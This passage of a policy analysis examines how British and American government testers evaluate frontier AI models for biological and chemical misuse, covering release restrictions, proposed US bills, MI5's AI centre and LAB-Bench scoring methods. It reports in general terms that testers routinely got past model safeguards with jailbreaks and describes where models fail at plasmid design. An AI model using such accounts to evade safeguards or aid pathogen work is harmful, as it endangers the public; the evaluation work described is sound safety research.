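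If Anthropic is right, the government used its strongest power on a minor weakness. Anthropic complained that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to obtain. Any body with the power to block a model for biological reasons would need a similar standard. The hardest part to judge would be how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, because that depends on how much the model adds to published science.

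Two weeks after the order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI complied, but *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that the company objected to this kind of gatekeeping becoming the default, saying it keeps advanced tools from the people who defend computer systems and leaves critical infrastructure more exposed.

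OpenAI could in principle have refused the White House's request, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is a strange word for a voluntary system, and it is hard to say how voluntary American testing was from June onwards.

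### The secret framework and the dispute over British access

The administration then wrote a framework for its reviews. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported in August that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open-weight models and doesn't restrict them once they are public. This is a large gap for biology because users can try to remove an open-weight model's protections.

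The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Only a select group of companies would know the details, according to Forlini (2026), and they could choose whether to take part. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but officials later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that lawmakers were already calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc". In September, President Trump asked the companies for a voluntary safety pact and called for "tremendous self-policing". By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

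In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. That is a reasonable concern if a model can find flaws in software the government uses.

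Even so, the request exposed a weakness in UK AISI's position. Despite the two institutes' 2024 agreement to share access, UK AISI can examine an American company's model only if the developer consents and, since September, apparently only if another government is also willing. Late British access could harm biological testing more than testing for hacking, because UK AISI found every biological weakness described in OpenAI's 2025 account.

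### Three bills that would let the government block a model

The United States has had one binding rule on AI safety tests, and it required companies to report their tests but did not govern the release of models. In January 2024, the Biden administration was about to require these reports under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The requirement came from the executive order that President Trump revoked a year later.

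As of early December 2026, members of Congress have proposed three bills that go much further, but none has become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations for advanced AI, and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

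| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What happens before release | The government can block a dangerous model | The developer needs the government's approval | The model must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
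| Other features | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Developers are liable for unintended actions their models take against others |

Giving a regulator the power to block releases would settle much of the argument about whether government testing produces safeguards or only information. If an evaluator found that a model gave serious help with a pathogen and the regulator stopped its release, the government would have provided the safeguard itself. The developer would still have to engineer a later, safer version, but it would have a much stronger reason to do so.

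Two of the bills, though, FRONTIER and MONITOR, would have private organisations do the testing. Under either bill, the government would gain the power to act on the results, but CAISI might do less testing itself. Only the SAFE AI Act would keep the testing within government, and it would extend it to models that a company uses internally. The Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately after the Act passed, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

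MONITOR would change less than its text suggests. Hashim and colleagues write that its licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A statute would still matter, because it could set out the grounds for refusing a licence, bind the next president, and let developers see in advance what they had to show.

### Whether a regulator would have seen less

Defenders of voluntary testing can reply that the testers' lack of power to stop a launch was an advantage. If a testing body has that power, a company has a reason to show it as little unfinished work as the law allows. Companies may show more, and show it earlier, to a body that is less of a threat to them.

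The testers did have deep access in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic both let them attack unreleased safeguards. They could therefore test during development, unlike a car regulator that crash-tests only finished cars.

It is much less clear that a regulator would have seen less. Neither Britain nor the United States had a regulator with power over these releases in 2025 to compare with. The nearest thing to a test is what Anthropic offered once the government had used compulsion. On 30 June 2026, the day the export controls ended, it promised government partners:

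- expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- Anthropic's own technical staff to work beside the evaluators
- the new safeguards it builds after a serious jailbreak, for independent testing
- a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.

These terms are at least as generous as those of 2025, and they came 18 days after the government forced the company to restrict its best models. So pressure did not make Anthropic cut off testers' access, and it may have led the company to offer more. Anthropic says the pledges also reflect nearly two years of earlier collaboration, and one case under unusual conditions can't settle the matter. But the company also wrote that the rules "should be codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers. It would be unlikely to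 ask for that if it shared models only because nobody could punish it for what the testers found, although it would also benefit from rules that bind its competitors.

Voluntary access was also uneven. NIST announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI 20 months after announcing its first two, and neither announcement includes Meta. A legal duty could have covered every large American developer from the same day.

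The reply also doesn't answer the sceptics' main complaint. Better access improves a tester's findings, but the developer still decides what to do with them. The reply is most persuasive on the parts of access that are hard to write into law. A statute can force a company to hand over a model, and the SAFE AI Act would put evaluators on site, but it is much harder to compel engineers to meet testers every week and explain candidly where they think their own monitor is weak.

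## The case that information for government is the proper product

The arguments so far have been about what developers did with government testers' findings. A third view is that the testers should be judged by how governments used those findings. A national weather service forecasts heavy rain, and councils and emergency services decide whether to close roads or put up flood barriers. A testing body could work the same way, telling ministers, security services and the public what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, and leaving the companies to build their own protections.

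Both testing bodies have described themselves in terms that partly fit this view. UK AISI says its purpose is to inform governments, and has said that its findings go to companies, British officials and allied governments. CAISI, which is part of a standards agency, calls its work measurement science. But UK AISI has never limited itself to measuring. Its home page says it also wants "to develop and test risk mitigations" and to affect how companies develop AI.

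### Why a government might want a measuring body

One reason is that testers who help build a safeguard are badly placed to judge it. OpenAI used UK AISI's attacks to improve its biological monitoring, then reported UK AISI's opinion that the system had become substantially stronger. That opinion may well be right, but UK AISI was partly judging its own work. Ministers could more easily trust a body that had not helped design the system.

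Governments can also take measures that companies cannot. If tests showed that a new model could guide a novice through most of the laboratory work for a dangerous pathogen, the developer could put a stricter filter on that model. A government could make the necessary DNA harder to buy, look for people trying to buy it, watch hospitals for unusual infections and prepare treatments. These measures would work whichever model an attacker used, and some would help even if the attacker used none.

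Reassuring results are also more valuable on this view. A finding that a model adds little danger does not lead to a safeguard, but it would help a minister decide how to divide money between AI controls and disease surveillance.

Supporters of this view can still accept that testers should tell companies about flaws, but they would set different priorities. With limited staff, a body focused on measurement would probably test more models, including those of developers that never ask for its help, and spend fewer weeks attacking one company's classifier.

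The view depends on governments using what they learn, which is hard to establish. A ministry can announce a biosecurity programme a month after an alarming test without anyone there having read the results. An official citing a finding as a reason for a decision would be better evidence.

### British policy on biological threats

Britain published its current Biological Security Strategy in June 2023, five months before it announced UK AISI. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025) covers the strategy's first two years. Its listed achievements include a permanent capability to evaluate how advanced AI could assist chemical and biological misuse. They also include a new threat assessment for chemical, biological and radiological security, which combines all sources of information and is meant to coordinate policy across departments.

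Test findings would belong in that assessment, but the government does not say that it included them. It says the testers worked with companies "to address risks and develop their own thresholds", meaning the levels of ability at which a company adds protections. The government's list of what its testing had achieved in biology therefore included influence on developers but no policy of its own. That fits the first view better than the third.

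If AI makes laboratory advice easier to get, control over materials matters more, so the screening of DNA orders is a good place to look for a policy response. British guidance from October 2024 recommends that companies making synthetic DNA to order check the customer and the sequence. The government has kept the option of making screening compulsory, but according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the guidance was still voluntary in October 2026. Ten months earlier, UK AISI had reported that models had overtaken its experts on biology questions. Ministers may have had good reasons to wait, but there is no public sign that this finding changed their minds.

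### The American draft guidance

The US AI Safety Institute published two drafts of its advice for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), the first in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. The second draft has an appendix that applies the advice to chemical and biological misuse.

The guidance asks developers to work out who might misuse a model and how, and to decide how much risk they will accept, before they build it. They should protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and release the model only if its safeguards are good enough. After release, they should watch for misuse and be open about how they manage the risk. The second draft puts more weight on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. For a chemical weapon, that means comparing an attacker who has the model with one who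 has only a search engine and a library.

All of this is voluntary, and no final version appears to have followed. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance within days of the second draft.

The dates also make it less likely that test findings shaped AI 800-1. US AISI issued the first draft before it had signed its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so results from those agreements cannot have influenced it. The second draft came out soon after the first two joint tests with UK AISI, and the testers' experience may have helped, but NIST presented the changes as a response to public comments. AI 800-1 is still an example of a measuring body sharing what it knows with every developer at once, but it leaves any action to the developers, which is the arrangement the sceptics complain about.

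### MI5's warning and its new centre

On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, the director general of Britain's domestic security service MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. His greatest concern about the misuse of AI was terrorists developing biological weapons or creating new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He said this had not yet happened. MI5 had, however, caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack.

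McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre inside MI5, which draws on experts from UK AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). He said it would "separate the bluster from the realities" and give government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views. It is MI5's third such centre, after those for terrorism and state threats. The intelligence agencies are also working with UK AISI to stay ahead of people who want to misuse AI (Khanna, 2026, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*).

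This is a real link between the testers and the security services, as the third view would predict, but it is a link through people. McCallum does not appear to have cited any test result for his warning about biology. EconoTimes itself chose to set the warning beside UK AISI's findings. MI5 also has other sources. The same article describes a September report in which Anthropic flagged five cases, over about nine months, of people using Claude for biological work with potential weapons applications. Anthropic did not claim that these users meant harm. Such records show what people try to do with a model, which a test cannot.

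The centre will have to deal with a disagreement about who poses the threat. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) quotes McCallum's worry that "comparatively low sophistication actors may have a capability uplift" if governments' guardrails fail. According to Constantin, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian that well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern, because AI amplifies existing expertise. She also said that people who have the information still face other barriers, such as materials, equipment and delivery.

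The right policy depends partly on whether models give more help to novices or to trained biologists. DNA screening should do most against a novice who has to order everything from a supplier. It would do less against a state with its own laboratories, where intelligence work matters more. Tests that compared the help a model gives each group would help a government decide how much to rely on each measure, even if no company changed anything in response.

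### The AI Biosecurity Lab

Eleven days after McCallum's speech, the British government announced a separate AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) sets out who will contribute what:

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| British government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing power and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
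| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, access to models and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaborations, and possibly access to its models |
| Basecamp Research, a British biology company | Access to its biological AI models and expertise |

The two largest company contributions are in kind. A model credit is a prepaid right to use a company's model, and honouring it normally costs the company less than its face value. The "up to £300mn" in the government's announcement is therefore not all cash.

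The Lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. It will begin by working to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures, rather than by testing models. Detection and countermeasures are the government's own means of protecting people. A vaccine developed faster protects people from natural pathogens as well as engineered ones, whichever model helped to make them.

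That breadth also makes it hard to credit the testers with the Lab's creation. Part of the Cabinet Office's reasoning was that AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity", but it cited no test. It mentioned UK AISI only as an example of how the Lab would recruit and run itself. The Lab's first two tasks both continue the 2023 strategy, which already called for earlier detection of threats and the ability to develop vaccines and treatments within 100 days, so ministers had reason to want the Lab even without UK AISI's findings. Those findings may have helped to persuade them, but the public evidence shows only that the findings came before the Lab.

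### A letter that did reach the prime minister

The clearest case of a government acting on its testers' advice concerns losing control of AI, not weapons. In a letter dated 29 November 2026, UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They called this conclusion highly uncertain and wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

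Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. He said his intervention had come from UK AISI and from conversations with other leaders and the AI companies, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The prime minister proposed four principles for an international agreement. One was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

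Here an official cited the testers' advice as a reason for acting, within a day of receiving it. UK AISI doesn't deserve all the credit, though, because Burnham had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The letter also gave a broad judgement about where AI is heading rather than the result of a particular test.

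Earlier in the autumn the government had acted on hacking. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced wider use of AI to defend government computers. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were also looking at how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents. The package included no measures specific to biology. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged companies not to release a system if they could not control its risks, but did not require them to comply.

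Ministers can see hacking happen. Burnham told MPs that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months. There has been no comparable run of biological attacks, so ministers must rely much more on tests, intelligence and expert opinion to judge that danger. This makes the information more valuable in biology than in hacking, but it also makes it easier for ministers to delay action.

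### Secret findings

Outsiders can see only some of what governments do with test results. The UK Government says it cannot disclose some work under its biosecurity strategy for national security reasons. A UK AISI finding may have led MI5 to open an investigation or the Ministry of Defence to buy a detector without the public knowing. Supporters of the third view can fairly say that a lack of public examples does not prove a lack of use. But they cannot count secret successes as evidence, and a body that produced nothing useful could offer the same defence.

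Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee has clearance and already oversees MI5. It could ask what the new centre did with biological findings and publish a short answer without the technical details. This check would be useful because ministers who receive "a single version of the truth" may never hear that experts disagree, and the British government's confident claims in 2002 about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons turned out to be wrong.

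Companies also withhold information. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning Burnham, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Byrne asked whether companies would really accept the new principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him intervention was needed, but he did not address the redactions.

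### Dependence on the companies

A measuring body is useful to ministers only if it will report things its sources would prefer to keep quiet. UK AISI already depends on the developers for access, and the Biosecurity Lab adds another tie to them. Up to two thirds of the Lab's announced support comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose biological safeguards UK AISI has attacked most publicly. The Lab does not test models, so it has no findings of its own to soften, but ministers who depend on the companies' help with vaccines may be less keen to see UK AISI publish a damaging result about them.

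There is no public evidence that this has happened. The companies also depend on governments, from which they want contracts and influence over future rules. UK AISI still reports that it could break every system it tested, although it often leaves out the names. The November letter was blunt about the state of safety techniques, but some in the industry had already told Burnham that they were worried too, so UK AISI probably lost little goodwill. A harder test of its independence would be a finding that a named company had released a model that gave serious help with a biological weapon.

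## What computer-based tests showed, from the 2024 joint evaluations to 2026

No government tester appears to have published a finding that a named model gives serious help with a biological or chemical weapon. A developer or minister using a test to choose a safeguard would want to know which model was tested, which dangerous step it can help with, and how much more it helps than a search engine. In late 2024, US AISI and UK AISI published biology results for two named models, but only on harmless research questions. UK AISI has since published results that come closer to dangerous work, but without naming the models.

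### The two joint tests of 2024

US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December. They gave each company their first findings before the release, but published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* on 19 November and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* on 18 December, after each model was on sale. Outsiders therefore could not have used the results to argue for a delay or for stronger protections at launch.

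Both models are now two years old and far behind current ones. Their scores record what government testers could show at the time, but are a poor guide to what AI can do today.

The institutes ran separate tests and discussed each other's methods. All the published biology results are American. US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. It chose LAB-Bench because models already did about as well as experts on textbook biology, so another textbook test would have revealed little. It used five of LAB-Bench's eight parts and considered three of them (SeqQA, CloningScenarios and ProtocolQA) the most relevant to biological risk, because they cover core skills for working with biological agents in a laboratory.

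### Tools, experts and skipped questions

The experts who set LAB-Bench's human baseline could use software for the questions on DNA sequences and cloning (copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into another). US AISI gave the models similar tools, according to its joint technical report with UK AISI on Sonnet. The models could write and run Python programs, with packages for handling sequences, simulating cloning and designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts.

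At each step, the model received the question and a record of its previous steps, and proposed a command. The testers' system ran the command and returned the result, and the model then proposed another command or gave its answer. US AISI read the logs of trial runs, found the mistakes that models commonly made with the software, and adjusted the set-up to prevent them. It gave the models no tools for the other three parts, where it didn't expect these packages to help.

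LAB-Bench can also offer "insufficient information" as an answer, which lets a person or a model skip a question. The experts had already taken the test with this option, but US AISI made the models choose a real answer every time. To make the scores comparable, US AISI adjusted the experts' scores as if they had guessed at random on the questions they skipped. For example, an expert who got 60 of 100 four-choice questions right and skipped 20 would score 65%, because random guessing would get five of the skipped questions right on average.

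This correction is reasonable, but it probably understates the experts' performance slightly, because someone who skips a question can often rule out one or two answers and would then guess better than chance.

US AISI also repeated the test in its original form, with skipping allowed and no tools. The models skipped more questions than the experts did and still got a smaller share of their attempted questions right.

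### The results for each part

The institutes showed the scores for each part in a bar chart and described in words how they compared with the experts' scores. The table gives these comparisons for the main set-up, which included tools for SeqQA and CloningScenarios. The margin of error is one standard error for a model that gets half the questions right.

| Part of LAB-Bench | Questions | What it covers | Standard error at 50% | Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
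|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Reading and changing DNA and protein sequences | 2.0 points | Slightly better | Weaker |
| CloningScenarios | 33 | Planning work that joins pieces of DNA in several steps | 8.7 points | Weaker | Weaker on one try, about equal by majority vote over 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Finding and correcting faults in laboratory instructions | 4.8 points | Weaker | Weaker |
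| FigQA | 181 | Interpreting figures in research papers | 3.7 points | Weaker | Weaker |
| TableQA | 244 | Interpreting tables in research papers | 3.2 points | Similar | Similar |

Tools greatly improved Sonnet's answers about DNA sequences. It scored well below the experts on every part except the tables when it had no tools, but slightly beat them on SeqQA when it did. The tools had no clear effect on its cloning score. A tester who left them out would have reported that Sonnet was worse than an expert at handling DNA, although any user with free software could have got expert-level answers from it. This lesson about how to test was probably the most useful one from the first joint test.

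### How the set-up changed o1's scores

A month later US AISI tried two further changes, which moved o1's scores in opposite directions. In the technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) first tested how much the models gained from seeing a list of possible answers. A model that knows 40% of the answers will score about 40% without the list, but 55% if it can guess the rest from four choices, because a quarter of its guesses will be right.

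US AISI removed the answer choices from five types of SeqQA question, with 40 questions of each type. It picked types with a single correct answer, such as the length of a copied piece of DNA, so that a computer could still mark them. On four of the types, o1 and the other models generally did worse without the choices. On the fifth, which asked how many pieces an enzyme would cut a DNA sequence into, o1 did about as well without them, perhaps because a list of answers does little to help a model find where the enzyme cuts.

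Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as a length of 380 where the answer was 379. A model that works out 380 can still pick 379 from a list of choices. A scientist checking whether an experiment had produced a piece of roughly the right length would hardly notice the difference, so strict marking probably made the fall look worse than it would be in practice. An error of one would matter more in a task where every letter of the DNA has to be in the right place.

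The other change raised o1's score. US AISI asked o1 each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and counted its most frequent answer. With a single try per question, o1 scored below the experts, but with this method it matched them.

Voting helps when a model's answers vary but the right one is the most common. If the model picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, then in 20 tries the right answer gets about eight votes and each wrong one about four, so the right answer usually wins. Voting lowers accuracy if the model picks a wrong answer most often. The improvement suggests that o1 could often work out the cloning questions but did not do so reliably.

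Giving the model 20 attempts at each question, when an expert had one, seems reasonable because a malicious user could also ask 20 times at little cost and pick the most common answer without knowing any biology. In the hacking tests, the institutes counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts, because an attacker can see when an attack has worked. A majority vote is the better measure for biology because someone reading advice about cloning can't immediately see whether it works. US AISI did not try a majority vote on SeqQA because asking 600 questions 20 times each would have cost too much.

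These results are a problem for any rule that ties a safeguard to "expert level". Under such a rule, o1 would have needed no extra protection for cloning when tested with one try but would have needed it when tested with 20, though its abilities were the same. A developer using such a rule has to decide beforehand how many tries the model gets, which tools it can use, and whether it sees a list of answers.

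### How much a score on 33 questions can show

A test uses a sample of the questions that testers could have asked. The standard error estimates how much a score might change if they had chosen other questions of the same kind. For a model that gets a share *p* of *N* questions right, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

For a model that gets half of its questions right, the standard error is √(0.25/33), or about 8.7 percentage points, on CloningScenarios and √(0.25/600), or about 2.0 points, on SeqQA. In the o1 report, the institutes divided by *N* − 1 instead of *N*, the number of questions, which changes the first figure to 8.8 and leaves the second as it was. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true ability from 33% to 67% on CloningScenarios and from 46% to 54% on SeqQA.

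US AISI found that o1 matched the experts on cloning, but the real gap could have been 15 points in either direction, because each cloning question is worth three points and the experts' score is also uncertain. SeqQA results are much more certain, although the test mostly covers calculations that software can already do. Cloning takes more planning and is closer to the work that testers worry about, but LAB-Bench had the fewest questions on it.

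The error bars also leave out uncertainty about how results might change with a different design for the agent (the model together with its tools and instructions), as US AISI and UK AISI point out. o1's results on cloning show that such changes can matter.

### What the joint reports left out

UK AISI also tested both models for biology, but both times the institutes wrote that UK AISI was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", though it published its hacking results for the same models in detail. UK AISI's half of the joint biology testing is therefore missing from the public record. It may well have been the more worrying half, since UK AISI already had a private set of questions chosen for their relevance to security.

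In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge that the American half of the tests covered practical research and not "unequivocally risky activities, such as biological weapons knowledge". This made the results safe to publish, but readers had to guess what they implied about dangerous work. A model that can plan the cloning of a harmless gene can probably help with a dangerous one, but LAB-Bench does not measure how much more it helps than a textbook.

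The version of o1 that the institutes received lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. It also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their instructions and added simple ways to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. Missing protections are normal in a capability test, but because of them the o1 report does not show how well the released product was defended. The institutes did test Sonnet's safeguards, and both found that known methods could routinely get past those in the version they were given. These tests were general and not specific to biology.

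In each report, the institutes wrote that readers should not take the results as a sign of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". They had limited time with each model and spent far less on running it than they would have paid a person to do the same tasks, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve. US AISI was also "uncertain" how o1's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk. It said it did not have better question sets or data from laboratory studies in which people completed relevant tasks with a model's help.

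That caution was justified, but it left little that readers could use. The finding that a model is slightly better than experts at reading DNA sequences doesn't show an engineer what a classifier should block. A minister could take some comfort from both models trailing the experts on three or more parts, though the testers had advised against reading the results that way. Anthropic and OpenAI probably learned more useful things in private, but whether they changed anything as a result is a separate question.

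### UK AISI's own questions

UK AISI had begun publishing biology and chemistry results six months before the first joint report. In *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, UK AISI (2024) described testing five publicly available models, identified only by colours, on more than 600 private questions. The questions covered basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and ways of automating or outsourcing biological work. Some were phrased as a novice would ask them and contained a misconception that the model had to notice, while others were phrased as an expert in a narrow field would ask them.

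Most of the models did about as well as people with doctorates or relevant work experience, who could search the web and had up to an hour for each question. On some advanced biology questions that called for new ideas, the model Purple beat the experts by suggesting particular versions of the gene-editing technique CRISPR. On questions about programming laboratory robots, models sometimes made up commands.

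The expert groups were small. Eleven people shared the advanced biology questions, three answered the chemistry questions, and two answered the basic biology questions. Results from three chemists are weak evidence about chemists in general.

These questions are open-ended, so models cannot gain by ruling out wrong answers, and answers usually run to 100 to 400 words. Having experts mark them all would be too slow and expensive, so another language model marks them using instructions that experts wrote for each question. In the May 2024 test, this automatic marker passed fewer than 1% of the answers that human markers had judged wrong, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. Its agreement with human markers was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.8 between human markers.

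Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, explain how UK AISI later handled this. When a new model is much stronger than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, experts typically mark 50 of its answers to each question set, and the team checks that the automatic marker agrees with them. They also report that when UK AISI paid people a bonus for each correct answer, some typed a short wrong answer to any question that looked too hard and moved on. Human scores lowered in this way would make a model look better by comparison than it is.

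Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen also write that a full assessment would always combine these questions with longer tasks or trials with people. They found it helpful to agree beforehand with the users of the results on which humans to compare a model with, so that everyone would know whether outperforming those humans was a cause for concern. This is good practice for a body that informs government, and it would partly resolve the difficulty with "expert level", but UK AISI has not published what its users agreed to treat as concerning.

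### The trends report and the missing sequel

The AI Security Institute published the largest set of British results in its trends report on 18 December 2025. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report was meant to give "a clear, authoritative picture" of what the most advanced systems can and cannot do.

On the biology questions, experts scored 38% of the available marks. The best models in 2022 scored about 23%, which is about 40% below the experts in relative terms. A model first overtook the experts at the beginning of 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to about 61%, or 60% above the experts in relative terms.

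The AI Security Institute also reported on questions about failed experiments, on which experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first outscored the experts in mid-2024. By the end of 2025 every leading model the institute tested did so, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. In mid-2025 models also began to beat experts on questions that included a photograph, such as one of a dish of bacteria that a novice could not interpret. Photographs matter because a beginner may not be able to describe the problem in words.

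In late 2024, UK AISI first saw models write protocols for dual-use biology procedures that its markers judged to be workable. It has also measured how much a model helps novices write protocols for recovering a virus, but that is a study of people as well as models.

The joint reports available to the public in December 2024 showed that Sonnet and o1 were both weaker than experts at finding faults in laboratory instructions. UK AISI later reported that a model had already beaten the institute's experts at a similar skill in summer 2024. The two results don't contradict each other, because the questions and the experts differed, and the model may have been neither Sonnet nor o1. But the published results looked more reassuring than those the government kept private, and outsiders learned of this a year later.

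The expert baselines also need careful interpretation. UK AISI counted people without doctorates as equivalent to those with them if they had, for example, four or more years' experience in biosecurity policy, and such a person may know little about why an experiment has failed. The 280 questions also cover many fields, and even a good biologist knows only one well, so a model that beats the average expert overall might lose to the right specialist on a number of questions. The average is still a fair comparison for a novice who has no specialist to ask.

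UK AISI did not set out to compare particular models or developers, and the trends report gives results for the best model at each date without naming it. The Sonnet and o1 results may be among them, but people outside the institute can't identify them. Since all the latest models beat experts at troubleshooting, the findings are a good argument for every developer of a leading model to have some protection against biological misuse. But a customer, journalist or member of parliament can't use them to judge whether a particular company's protections match its model's abilities.

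There has been no second trends report. The UK AI Security Institute's list of its own work, up to 25 November 2026, includes only two posts from its chemistry and biology team that year, both dated 26 October. Over the same months, the institute published hacking results for Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. Since it was willing to name those models, it probably publishes little on biology more because the subject is dangerous than out of deference to developers.

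### Designing a plasmid

UK AISI's plasmid design test comes closest to an actionable public finding because it shows the step where models failed. By late 2025, models could find the DNA sequences they needed in online databases, even in the hard variant, where UK AISI asked for the pieces of a virus without naming them. They struggled to complete a whole design, partly because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

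This result is more useful to a developer than a score on a question set because it separates a part of the work that models had mastered from a part that still required a trained person. It also gives testers something definite to watch for in the next model. A developer could decide in advance to add protections once a model completes the hard variant from start to finish.

UK AISI also suggested that AI help might cut plasmid design from weeks to days. It gave no timings to support this, and a person still had to put the pieces in order.

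The finding is also going out of date, because it covers only models released up to October 2025. UK AISI has apparently published no newer result on plasmids, and the October 2026 posts are about other subjects, so the public does not know whether models still fail at the same step. They may no longer do so, given how fast they have improved at other long tasks with software.

One of the October posts, UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), introduces ReproBAIT, a test the institute built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools publish only part of how a tool works, to protect its commercial value or to limit misuse. ReproBAIT measures whether a coding agent can rebuild the tool from what is public. If agents can, withholding the details is a weaker safeguard than it seems. ReproBAIT tests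 a safeguard already in use, so developers could use the results directly when deciding how much to publish.

### Newer tests by other organisations

Private researchers and companies have moved well beyond the questions of 2024, and a government tester who repeated the 2024 test today would learn very little. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou et al., 2026) reports that models had come close to the maximum score, or passed human level, on several parts of the original LAB-Bench. Models had also overtaken the experts on the cloning questions, although the human baseline for that part had known weaknesses.

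LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which are not multiple choice. In the new cloning tasks, a model has to design the whole procedure, including the DNA, the enzymes and every step, and a program then simulates it to see if it works. Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the matching parts of the old benchmark. The cloning section, already small in the old benchmark, has shrunk to 14 tasks. At 50% accuracy its standard error is about 13 points, so scores are still imprecise where precision would help most.

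SecureBio's ABC-Bench includes a task in which a model writes the program for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, three laboratory runs of such a program all joined the DNA correctly. SecureBio cautions that the results cover a small part of what an attacker would need, and do not show that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop.

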